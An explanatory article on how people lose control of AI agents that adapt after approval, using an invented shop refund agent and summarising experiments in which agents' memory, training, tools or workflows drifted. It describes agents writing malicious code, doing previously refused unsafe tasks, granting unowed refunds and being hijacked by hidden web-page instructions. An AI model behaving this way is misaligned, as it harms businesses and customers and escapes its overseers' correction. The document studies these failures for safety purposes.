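# Loss of Human Control over AI Systems That Adapt on Their Own

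## People, AI agents and the decisions between them

Loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI), a subject in AI safety and governance, means that people can no longer decide what an AI system does or correct what it has done. Control is harder to keep over systems that continue to change after people have tested and approved them. These systems store memories, build new tools, rewrite their own procedures or update the weights they learned in training. A system approved in March may behave differently in June, quite possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

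The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 describes two ways people could lose control of AI systems. In active loss of control, a system undermines the people in charge of it, for example by deceiving them. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising proper oversight, even if the system isn't hostile. This can happen because the system's decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to follow, because people trust automated decisions too much, or because competition pushes a company to automate more than it can supervise. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house of the British Parliament, described both routes ahead of a debate in January 2026. It also quoted an October 2025 speech by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. He spoke of future autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, but added that he was "not forecasting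 Hollywood movie scenarios".

Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, thought a gradual takeover of decisions by AI systems was perhaps more plausible than a sudden takeover by a single system. People might not quite notice until they depended on the systems too heavily to take the decisions back. They imagine a police force that deploys AI to make a community safer. The system drives down complaints and hides information about failures, so reported safety goes up. By the time anyone notices, undoing the arrangement may be very difficult or impossible. Their argument assumes that AI becomes good enough for people to want to automate most of the economy with it, and that people still do not understand it well enough to be sure it pursues what they intended. But the problem in the police example can arise at any scale, even in a small shop, because a system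 can get better at what someone measures without getting better at what they wanted.

### From model to agent

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes in text, produces text and then stops. It cannot send an email or move money by itself.

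An AI agent is a model together with software, called a scaffold or harness, that turns the model's output into actions so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a payment system. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and the software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model. This loop repeats until the task is done or something halts it. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes agents similarly, as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy and use tools as needed. The article uses "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a task, though "a team of agents" is a plainer term.

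The difference between a model and an agent matters for control in two ways. First, the same model can run in thousands of agents, and it can be harmless in one that drafts letters but cause financial losses in one that pays invoices. Second, an agent's behaviour depends on everything its software gives the model, including notes from earlier work, so it can change even when the model's weights do not.

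### Autonomy and adaptivity

The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says in its definition of an AI system that such systems differ in "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". People often confuse the two. Autonomy is how much a system does between human decisions. Adaptiveness is how much, how fast and in which parts a system changes itself in use. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes because of what it has encountered since people last approved it.

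Either property can occur without the other:

| | Not adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Little autonomy | A calculator | A spam filter that learns but only recommends |
| Much autonomy | A fixed autopilot | An agent that learns and acts |

A calculator works only when someone presses the keys, and it always gives the same answer to the same sum. An autopilot with fixed rules can fly an aircraft for hours with no human decision in between. It responds to every gust using the rule its engineers certified, so it does not adapt, though it can appear to. A spam filter can adapt without acting on its own. Each time its owner marks a message as junk, the filter updates its estimate of what junk looks like, so it may flag a newsletter today that it passed a month ago. But the filter only attaches a warning, and the owner decides what to do with the message.

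A simple test can distinguish adapting from responding. A tester puts the system in the same situation before and after a month of use, with the same information available apart from whatever the system has itself stored. If it behaves differently because of what happened during the month, it is adaptive. A single odd reply from a language model does not show that it has adapted, because its wording often varies by chance from one run to the next. By this test, the filter is adaptive and the autopilot is not.

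The boundary of autonomy is less clear, because how much autonomy a system has depends partly on what the people around it do. Suppose a spam filter moves suspected junk into a folder that its owner never opens. Formally, the filter still only makes recommendations, but in practice it now decides which messages the owner reads, even though nobody has changed its code.

### A shop's refund agent

An invented case combines both properties. An online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. The agent can read orders, write replies and grant refunds of up to $100 without asking anyone. After each conversation, the customer may leave a rating of one to five stars. If a reply earns four or five, the software stores it with a short description of the problem. When another customer has a similar problem, the software finds the best-rated replies and gives them to the model as examples to follow.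 This changes the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights. Customers who get a refund are more likely to leave five stars than those who get an apology, so the stored examples will probably favour refunds.

Several parties have a stake in this agent. The developer is the company that trained the model and can replace or withdraw it. The deploying company is the shop, whose manager wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the payment system. The user is the customer who types the complaint. The government writes the consumer law that determines when a buyer is owed money, and can penalise a shop that breaks it. The agent also affects people who never chose to deal with it. For example, a small supplier might have a contract that makes it bear the cost of every refunded item. The supplier sees the deductions at the end of the month but not the conversations that led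 to them. Whittlestone and Clarke noted the same problem on a far larger scale with the algorithms that select content on Facebook and YouTube, which are mostly opaque to those they affect most.

People can make at least five kinds of choice about the refund agent.

| Choice | What someone has to settle | How often it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | What the agent is for: contented customers, low costs, fair treatment, or some mixture | Rarely |
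| The limits | The $100 ceiling, the tools within reach, the cases that go to staff | Rarely |
| Single refunds | Whether this customer gets money back | Hundreds of times a day |
| Changes to the memory | Which replies enter the store and which leave it | After almost every well-rated conversation |
| Stopping | Whether to pause the agent, and for how long | Seldom, and then in a hurry |

Each row is a decision point, a place in a system's operation or upkeep where a human could make a choice, whether or not one does. An employee could approve every refund, and in some shops one does. In this shop, the manager deliberately gave that choice to the agent when setting the ceiling, so the agent has autonomy that the manager knows about.

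Without the memory, the shop would have only four rows to consider. Adaptivity adds a decision point about what to store. It is easy to overlook because storing a well-liked reply feels like bookkeeping, but the stored replies shape the next hundred refunds. The manager decided only to switch the memory on, and the software has since used star ratings to make every decision about its contents.

### Agents in late 2026

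AI agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they run in large teams. On 20 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Teams of agents have also grown. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with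 no researcher steering them.

The "working week" describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended, so it does not measure autonomy. It is a time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the hours a human expert would need for a task. At the 50% horizon, an agent has an even chance of success. METR's established tasks are also mostly software work with a clear, automatically checkable result, and agents do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and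 that none met the standard it sets for employees.

Company data show the same pattern. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026, agents inside OpenAI completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that at an 80% success rate, benchmark trends imply agents can handle tasks of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal data support tasks of only about twelve minutes. The larger number is reconstructed from other test scores, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Still, agents are clearly much less dependable on messy work than on clean tests, and they are improving quickly on both. This combination is awkward for a shop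 manager, because people have few reasons to keep checking an agent that usually succeeds.

The Fermat experiment also shows how people and agents divide decisions in practice. In September, a researcher had directed dozens of agents through an earlier version of the project, which took 11 days. For the second run, the staff gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the definitions needed to read them, 47 smaller results already proved in the first attempt, and a one-sentence outline of the classical proof. They named one agent as lead and 999 as helpers, and ran each in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. The agents decided everything else, including how to split up the proof and which agent would work on which part. A software classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, a job no person could have done for a thousand agents at once.

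So people kept control of the goal and the limits, and the agents made the choices in between. OpenAI describes a similar split in its own laboratories. According to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

However, leaving the method to agents is less risky in proving Fermat's Last Theorem than in running the shop. The proof was written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step, so people could know whether the result was right without overseeing the method. The shop has no comparable check. From a five-star rating, the manager can learn that a customer was pleased, but not whether the refund was owed or what the supplier lost by it.

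The manager of that shop can still lower the ceiling, empty the memory or switch the agent off, and would probably say that the shop is in control. Whether that is true depends on three questions that arise for any system that changes itself in use. The first is what it means for no human to have full control of a system that someone can still switch off. The second is which decisions humans lose control of first, and why. The third is who among the developer, the shop, the customers, the government and the supplier can still act in time to change the outcome.

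## How a system changes after people have approved it

The shop's manager approved the refund agent in March, and by June thousands of star ratings had changed it somewhat. To judge whether the shop still controls the agent, we need to know what changed and how.

The before-and-after test for adaptivity is exact when it compares probabilities instead of single replies. An agent has adapted if what it encountered in use has changed how likely it is to take some action in a given situation, and the size of the change measures how much it has adapted. If the approved version refunds 30% of customers who complain about a scratched mug and today's version refunds 45%, the difference is 15 percentage points. Dividing that by the number of weeks or conversations since approval gives the speed of adaptation.

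The definition also covers which parts changed. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October survey covering 683 papers, describe an agent at step $t$ as four parts:

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\Theta_t, \mathcal{M}_t, \mathcal{T}_t, \mathcal{W}_t)$$

$\Theta_t$ is the model's weights. Further training changes them, and nobody can tell the effect by looking at the numbers. $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the memory, usually text that a person could read given enough time. $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the set of tools and skills, which grows when, for example, an agent writes a small program to calculate postage and keeps it for next time. $\mathcal{W}_t$ is the workflow, meaning the order of the steps and, in a team of agents, which agent passes what to which. The workflow changes when, for example, an agent starts drafting three replies and sending the best one.

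Chen and colleagues call an agent stateful if it keeps information from one turn to the next, adaptive if it updates that information from experience, and self-evolving if it makes the updates itself while it runs. The refund agent is self-evolving by this definition.

### The loop

The survey writes self-evolution as a loop. In each round, the agent takes in some of its surroundings and acts:

$$o_t = O(g_t, \mathcal{E}_t), \qquad \tau_t \sim \pi_{\mathcal{A}_t}(\cdot \mid o_t, g_t)$$

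It then gets feedback, which can depend on the goal, on what the agent did, and on its surroundings before and after:

$$f_t = \mathcal{F}(g_t, \tau_t, \mathcal{E}_t, \mathcal{E}_{t+1})$$

From the feedback and the record of its actions, the software around the agent proposes updates:

$$\Delta_t = \mathcal{P}_{\psi}(f_t, \tau_t, \mathcal{A}_t, \mathcal{E}_{t+1})$$

Finally, the software selects one of them and makes it part of the agent:

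$$\delta_t^{\star} \sim \pi_{\psi,t}^{\text{evo}}(\cdot \mid \Delta_t, c_t, \hat{u}_t), \qquad \mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}_{\psi}(\delta_t^{\star}, \mathcal{A}_t)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| $g_t$ | The goal of the current task | Settle this complaint |
| $\mathcal{E}_t$ | Everything outside the agent, such as requests, files and web pages | The customer's message and the order database |
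| $o_t$ | What the agent takes in from outside | The message and this customer's order |
| $\tau_t$ | The trace, a record of what the agent did | The reply and the refund |
| $f_t$ | The feedback | One to five stars |
| $\Delta_t$ | The candidate updates | Save the reply, merge it with older ones, or do nothing |
| $\hat{u}_t$ | A score that stands in for usefulness | The stars again |
| $c_t$ | The safety and authorisation checks an update must pass | The text contains no card numbers |
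| $\delta_t^{\star}$ | The selected update | Save the reply |
| $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$ | The agent after the update | The agent the next customer meets |

$O$ lets information in. $\pi_{\mathcal{A}_t}$ is how the agent acts with its current parts, and the sign $\sim$ means that chance plays a role, so the same complaint can get two different replies. $\mathcal{F}$ produces the feedback, $\mathcal{P}$ proposes updates, $\pi^{\text{evo}}$ selects among them, and $\mathcal{U}$ applies the selected update to the agent, revises it, ignores it or quarantines it. The small $\psi$ stands for the settings of the update process.

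### How one refund becomes a rule

Suppose that, besides storing well-rated replies, the shop's software merges similar ones into one-line lessons and copies the lessons it uses most into the instructions that open every conversation. All the numbers here are invented. On the day of approval, the agent would refund 4 of every 100 customers who are owed nothing.

In the first turn, a parcel is twelve days late, and the shop promises a refund after ten. The agent refunds $40 and the customer leaves five stars. The software can save the reply or do nothing, and it saves "Late parcel, refunded $40, five stars" because the rating is high and the text contains no card number. The record is true and the refund was owed, but the software will now retrieve that record whenever a customer mentions lateness, and the 4 in 100 rises to 9 in 100.

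Next, a customer whose parcel is two days late asks when it will come. The shop owes nothing yet, but the agent is given the saved example, refunds $25 and gets five more stars. The software can now merge the two records into one lesson: "When a parcel is late, a refund earns five stars." The lesson omits the ten-day condition. The software selects it because it has a perfect average rating and takes up less room than two records. The agent now gives refunds in 25 of 100 cases.

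In the third turn, a customer asks whether a lamp comes in green and is disappointed that it doesn't. The closest match the software finds is the lesson about late parcels, so the agent takes $15 off the customer's last order. The customer gives five stars, and the software widens the lesson to "Disappointed customers give five stars after a refund." Because it has used the lesson so often, the software also copies it into the opening instructions. The lesson has moved from $\mathcal{M}$ into $\mathcal{W}$, and the agent now gives refunds to 60 in 100 disappointed customers. If 100 such customers write in each day and the average refund is $30, the daily cost has risen from $120 to $1,800.

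Every refund stayed under the $100 ceiling and every update passed its check. The manager approved a memory, and nobody approved the rule.

Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from what they call activation authority, the right of a stored item to influence a later decision. A shop may keep an angry customer's letter on file without doing what the letter demands. The refund agent's mistake is that its check $c_t$ covers only storage. After that, a high score is enough to turn an entry from a record into an example and then into an instruction. The survey presents this as a possible way for an agent to drift and doesn't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict. Most five-star replies are probably good replies. The software could still mark each entry with the cases it may influence, such as "parcels more than ten days late", and require a person's consent before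 an entry becomes an instruction.

### Adapting and being updated

A developer can change an agent's behavior without the agent adapting on its own. The developer may retrain the model on conversations from many companies, test the result and release it, or replace the model with a new version. To a shop using the agent, this may feel much like adaptation, since the agent is stingier than it was the day before and nobody at the shop asked for that. But someone at the developer decided on that particular change before it took effect and could have declined it, whereas nobody makes that decision when an agent adapts.

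This test also classifies less obvious cases. If a developer schedules a job that retrains the model every night on the day's ratings and deploys the result without human review, the system is adaptive, even though the training runs on the developer's own computers. If an employee uploads a new price list, the shop has updated the agent, so that change doesn't make the agent adaptive. An industrial controller that retunes itself as a machine wears is adaptive, although it contains no language model.

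Random variation is hard to rule out as the cause of an apparent change in behavior. An agent that refunds 30% of a certain kind of complaint can easily grant one refund in one batch of ten and five in the next. A tester would need roughly 160 runs of the old version and 160 of the new to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 45%. A manager who reads a few conversations will tend to miss real changes or see ones that aren't there.

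An agent can adjust within one conversation without adapting. For example, if a customer says she is deaf, the agent may stop suggesting that she phone. The approved agent is responding to what it has read, and the effect ends with the conversation. But if the software saves a summary for her next visit, the conversation has changed the agent, which counts as adaptation from then on.

### What happened when researchers let agents change

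*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory tests that closely resemble the invented shop example, with agents that changed in each of the four parts. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-change in a direction nobody intended. The table gives one result for each part, as a share of safe replies or refusals, so higher is safer.

| Part | Test | Before | After | After attempted repair |
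|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A 7-billion-parameter model, safe replies to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | A coding agent, refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | An agent offered outside code with hidden malicious parts, refusals | Not measured | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | A group of coding steps, refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

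Absolute-Zero is a training method that updates a model's weights by having it invent coding problems and then solve them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. Shao and colleagues compared four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe replies fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four. The two models that specialised in code refused just under a third of requests for malicious software before the training, and 0.6% and 5.0% after it.

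The practice problems were ordinary programming exercises, and a reviewer who read every one would have found no reason to object. When Shao and colleagues trained one of the coding models to imitate the correct solutions instead of learning by trial and error, its share of safe replies fell further, to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after trial-and-error training. So a developer doing routine training on harmless data can cause the same kind of loss as a system that trains itself. But a developer can have someone run HarmBench before deciding whether to release the model, while a system that trains itself and keeps working may have no release decision at which to test it.

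A second experiment on changes to a model's weights used SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and practises on tasks it recently failed. After training, it completed 55.3% of a set of unsafe tasks, up from 39.5%. Some of that increase probably came from greater competence, since its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. Competence can't explain all of it, though, because the trained agent carried out requests it had previously refused, such as inserting a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers.

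To test the effect of memory, the researchers gave a large coding model three rounds of practice at repairing software and let it keep notes on strategies drawn from its past attempts. Its weights did not change. When the model had these notes in view, the share of requests for malicious code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

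Shao and colleagues tested whether memory of past actions can lead an agent to behave unsafely. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a new request and a history of actions and ratings that made some shortcut look successful. Seven models gave no unsafe responses when they had no memory. With the histories, in one run, GPT-5 responded unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. In one case, a customer asked only what the exchange policy was, and the agent issued a refund.

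They also ran 100 rounds of simulated customer service and tested the agent with ten questions after every tenth round. It stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. Ten questions are a coarse measure, and the experiment covered only one kind of service and one model. Still, drift this abrupt would be hard to catch with a monthly inspection, because the agent gave no sign of it in round 50.

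The tool experiment had 25 cases. In each, an agent first got a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and could save the program it wrote. It then got a similar job with a trap, such as an archive built to write files outside the folder. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second jobs ended unsafely, sometimes because the saved program was faulty and sometimes because the agent used a sound program carelessly. In another test, the researchers created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular public projects, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the samples.

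The workflow result is the strangest because every part of the new workflow looked harmless. Over 20 rounds, software searched for a better arrangement of steps and settled on three independent attempts followed by a step that picks one. When the request was for malicious code, the picking step tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which was often the most harmful. Attacks succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 54.4%.

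Performance nearly always improved where the researchers measured it. The coding agent with a memory solved 60% of 50 software repair tasks, up from 46%, and the new workflow raised accuracy on programming exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%. A manager who watched only those numbers would have seen no reason to stop the changes.

### How well the repairs worked

Shao and colleagues proposed simple fixes. For the weights, they trained the model further on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently. This reduced unsafe responses in the 40 invented cases from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, without lowering performance on the software repairs. Warning the agent to check outside code before using it helped most by far. For tools that agents make themselves, they suggested automatic security checks but didn't test them.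 Where safety had been measured before the system changed, no fix fully restored it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven newer models. In customer service, ten of the eleven gave unsafe responses in at least 90% of cases when they had the misleading memories. Nine of those ten gave none without the memories. The sales results are weaker evidence of the memories' effect, since most models failed 40% to 80% of those cases with no memory.

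The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe response in any of the four fields despite misleading memories. But it reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases, so resistance in one part of an agent doesn't guarantee resistance in another.

Reminders again had uneven effects. With a reminder, the unsafe rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. Two other models' unsafe rates in sales rose by 20 percentage points each. With malicious outside code, a warning cut Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 94.99% to 2.68%, but cut one ByteDance model's only from 88.35% to 83.03%. A shop that relies on a reminder would have to test it on its own model and in its own line of business, and again each time the model changed.

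Liu and colleagues also found a case where agents' changes to themselves did no harm. They let agents built on OpenClaw, a free agent program, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and exposed each to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. Attacks succeeded less often on all four models. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% on the weakest model, but the strongest had only one fewer successful attack out of 30. This is probably because 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness. An agent that learns from what it encounters can become more careful if that material encourages caution, but a shop owner who uses such an agent doesn't choose the customers it will learn from.

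These experiments don't measure how often deployed systems move away from what people approved. The researchers wrote the memories to make bad shortcuts look good, while a real shop's memory would also hold many refusals that customers accepted. The 100-round experiment used simulated customers. An AI model judged most of the responses, though in the memory test human judges agreed with nearly all of its verdicts. The tests mostly left out protections that companies can put around an agent, such as spending limits, filters and human approval. Developers have since replaced the models tested. The experiments do show that each of the four parts can lead an agent away from what people approved, even while its performance improves. In the memory, weights and workflow cases, this happened without an attacker. The researchers did not check whether their repairs lasted as the agents kept changing,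 and Chen and colleagues find the same gap across the field.

### Laws for products that change

Product approval normally rests on the assumption that the product sold is the same as the one examined. The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers systems for which that isn't true. Its definition of an AI system includes those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The word "may" means that the definition also includes systems that never change.

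Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The provider must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

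Under Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, a change to a system that goes on learning is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the Act, adds that the assessment must have covered those changes. So the provider gets approval for a range of changes that the system may later undergo.

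The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, in force since 27 July and reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left this wording unchanged but delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit and law enforcement now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, they begin on 2 August 2028. The amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. Because these duties were delayed, the rule on changes fixed in advance has no practical record yet. A related rule, on when someone who modifies an AI system takes on the legal duties of its provider, leaves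 wide room for interpretation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a new device. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each. Other modifications may still require one, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, quoting the agency.

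In a hypothetical case, a company sells software that marks suspicious spots on lung scans. Under its plan, the company may retrain the software on images from new makes of scanner, but it must test the retrained version on 1,000 scans the software has never seen and cannot release it if it finds fewer than 95% of the tumours. The FDA would know beforehand what may change and what would block the change. By the test given earlier, this software is updated rather than adaptive if the company decides on each release. The plan could also suit an adaptive device, but the test would then have to run automatically.

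### Approving a range for the refund agent

The AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't apply to a shop's refund agent, but the manager could borrow the idea. The easiest range to write down would allow changes to the memory but not to the weights, tools or instructions. That limit would have stopped the third turn, when a lesson moved into the opening instructions. But by then the agent was already refunding 25 in 100 customers who were owed nothing. Shao and colleagues' memory agents also went wrong when only their memories changed.

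A limit on single actions does no better, because the agent never exceeded the $100 ceiling on each one. A daily limit would at least cap the loss, but on a busy day it would also turn away customers who are owed money.

The manager would do better to limit behaviour. Each night, the software could test the agent, with the day's new entries added, on 300 saved complaints from customers who are owed nothing. The entries would take effect only if the agent refunded no more than 10% of those complaints. The true record from the first turn, which raised the rate to 9%, would probably pass, but the lesson from the second turn would clearly fail. Some evidence supports checking changes before they take effect. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that independent auditing cut the share of self-made safety tools with vulnerabilities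 from 44.78% to 8.20% in one set of programming tasks.

The software has to compare each night's agent with the version the manager approved. If it compares the agent with the previous night's instead and tolerates a rise of one point, the rate can climb 30 points in a month without the agent ever failing the check. The 300 complaints may not include anyone asking about a green lamp. When the shop or a new consumer law changes the terms, some customers in the saved complaints who weren't owed a refund will be owed one, and somebody has to go through the complaints again. That person needs to know what each customer is owed, which the star ratings didn't record.

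The lung software's maker can list the intended changes because there are few of them. Even with better testing, the refund agent's manager can't do the same, because the agent's memory can take in any sentence from a well-rated conversation. The manager can only set tests that the changed agent must pass. The AI Act exempts changes that the provider has "pre-determined", but it doesn't make clear whether a set of tests would count.

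## What it is to be in control

Whether the shop controls its refund agent, as its manager says, depends on what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long discussions of losing control over AI often don't establish this. Engineers, cyberneticists and philosophers have all proposed definitions, and by each definition, something different has gone wrong at the shop by June.

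### Control as a feedback loop

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. Chin and colleagues call the steps of such a loop sensing, decision-making and intervention. On the simplest definition, people control a process if they run a loop that keeps it within the limits they want. The manager has a loop too. Every Friday the manager looks at the average star rating and the refund bill, decides whether anything needs to change, and can then lower the ceiling or edit the memory.

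Two concepts from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies these loops, help to judge whether the manager's loop is good enough. Both concern a system's state, which is everything about it at a given moment that affects what it will do next. A system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the inputs can work out its state by watching its outputs for long enough.

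The refund agent isn't observable from the refund bill, which doesn't show whether customers were owed their refunds. A day's total of $1,800 might mean that the agent paid $30 each to 60 customers who were owed refunds, or to 60 who weren't. More days of totals won't distinguish the two cases, and neither will star ratings, because customers are pleased either way. To tell the cases apart, the manager would have to compare conversations with order records.

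How much control a manager has over the agent depends on what the manager can adjust. A manager who can change only the payment ceiling can make the agent pay less to everyone, but can't make it pay for the parcel that came twelve days late and refuse the customer who wanted a green lamp. The manager has more control if they can also delete entries from the agent's memory, but if the agent had learned through its weights instead, there would be no entries to delete.

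A system can be observable or controllable without being both. An auditor who has every log but no password can't change the agent, and a manager who can edit everything but sees only star ratings won't know when to edit. Both properties also describe only what is possible, so the agent may be controllable in the textbook sense even if nobody at the shop would find the right edits in a year.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how a control loop fails when the process inside it contains AI. It builds on engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), and its procedure for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In this theory, an accident happens when a system leaves its safe limits, which counts as a failure of control even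 if every part worked as designed.

A human supervisor's control depends heavily on their understanding of how the process works and how it will respond, which STAMP calls the process model. This understanding can be wrong from the start, for example because the tests before release couldn't distinguish what the developer wanted from what the training rewarded. It can also go out of date when the AI changes by learning in use, which Barrett and colleagues list among the things a supervisor may fail to notice.

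The manager's understanding dates from March, before the agent's opening instructions included the faulty lesson about disappointed customers. The ratings are accurate and the software enforces the ceiling, but the manager does nothing, which would have been sensible in March.

STPA sorts a supervisor's mistakes into four kinds: not acting when needed, acting when not needed, acting at the wrong time, and acting for the wrong length of time. A manager with an outdated picture of the agent could make any of them. The manager might leave the faulty lesson alone because ratings are high, or empty the memory when refunds have risen only because of a postal strike. The manager might also delete the lesson too late, after the software has copied it into the opening instructions, or pause the memory for a weekend and switch it back on with the lesson still there.

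Following Leveson, Barrett and colleagues note that control often decays well before anything goes wrong, for instance because people grow complacent when nothing has failed. After an accident, investigators tend to address the event that triggered it. At the shop, that would mean forbidding refunds for complaints about colour and leaving the memory as it was. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and procedures that check each change for new weaknesses. Such procedures are harder to apply to an adaptive agent because they usually begin when someone proposes a change. Nobody proposed the lesson about disappointed customers, so the software itself would have to start the check.

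The paper's evidence is limited. Its worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats for bomb threats, and it covers only a simple arrangement with human supervisors. The paper doesn't fully address AI systems that modify their own training. Its account of the outdated supervisor is still persuasive, because it assumes only that a process changes without the supervisor knowing.

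A loop alone is not enough to define control, because that definition leaves out whose purposes the loop serves. The refund agent's memory is also part of a loop, one that is fairly good at raising ratings. Someone who looked at the shop in June could see a loop working well and not notice that it wasn't serving the manager's purposes.

### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he set out a limit on what any controller can do, the law of requisite variety. Variety here is a count of different possibilities. Let $V_D$ be the number of different disturbances that a controller may face, $V_R$ the number of different responses it can make, and $V_O$ the number of different outcomes that remain when it responds as well as it can. Then

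$$\log_2 V_O \ge \log_2 V_D - \log_2 V_R$$

The law holds on one condition: the same response to two different disturbances must always lead to two different outcomes.

Suppose the agent's memory has six entries, each either sound or faulty. The memory can then be in $2^6 = 64$ different conditions, and these are the disturbances the manager has to deal with. The software keeps the entries in three folders of two, and the manager can only keep or delete a whole folder, which allows $2^3 = 8$ responses. The outcome is the list of mistakes left afterwards, meaning faulty entries kept and sound entries deleted. The condition holds, because deleting the same folders from two different memories leaves two different lists of mistakes. So

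$$\log_2 V_O \ge 6 - 3 = 3, \qquad V_O \ge 2^3 = 8$$

The manager has eight responses for 64 possible memories, so at least one response has to be used for eight or more of them. If different memories always end differently under the same response, at least eight different outcomes remain, and only one of them is a memory without mistakes. To get the memory right every time, the manager would need 64 responses, which here means being able to delete entries one by one.

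Each new entry doubles the number of states the memory can be in. With 20 entries, there are 1,048,576 possible states. An agent that stores a reply after almost every well-rated conversation passes 20 entries in less than a morning.

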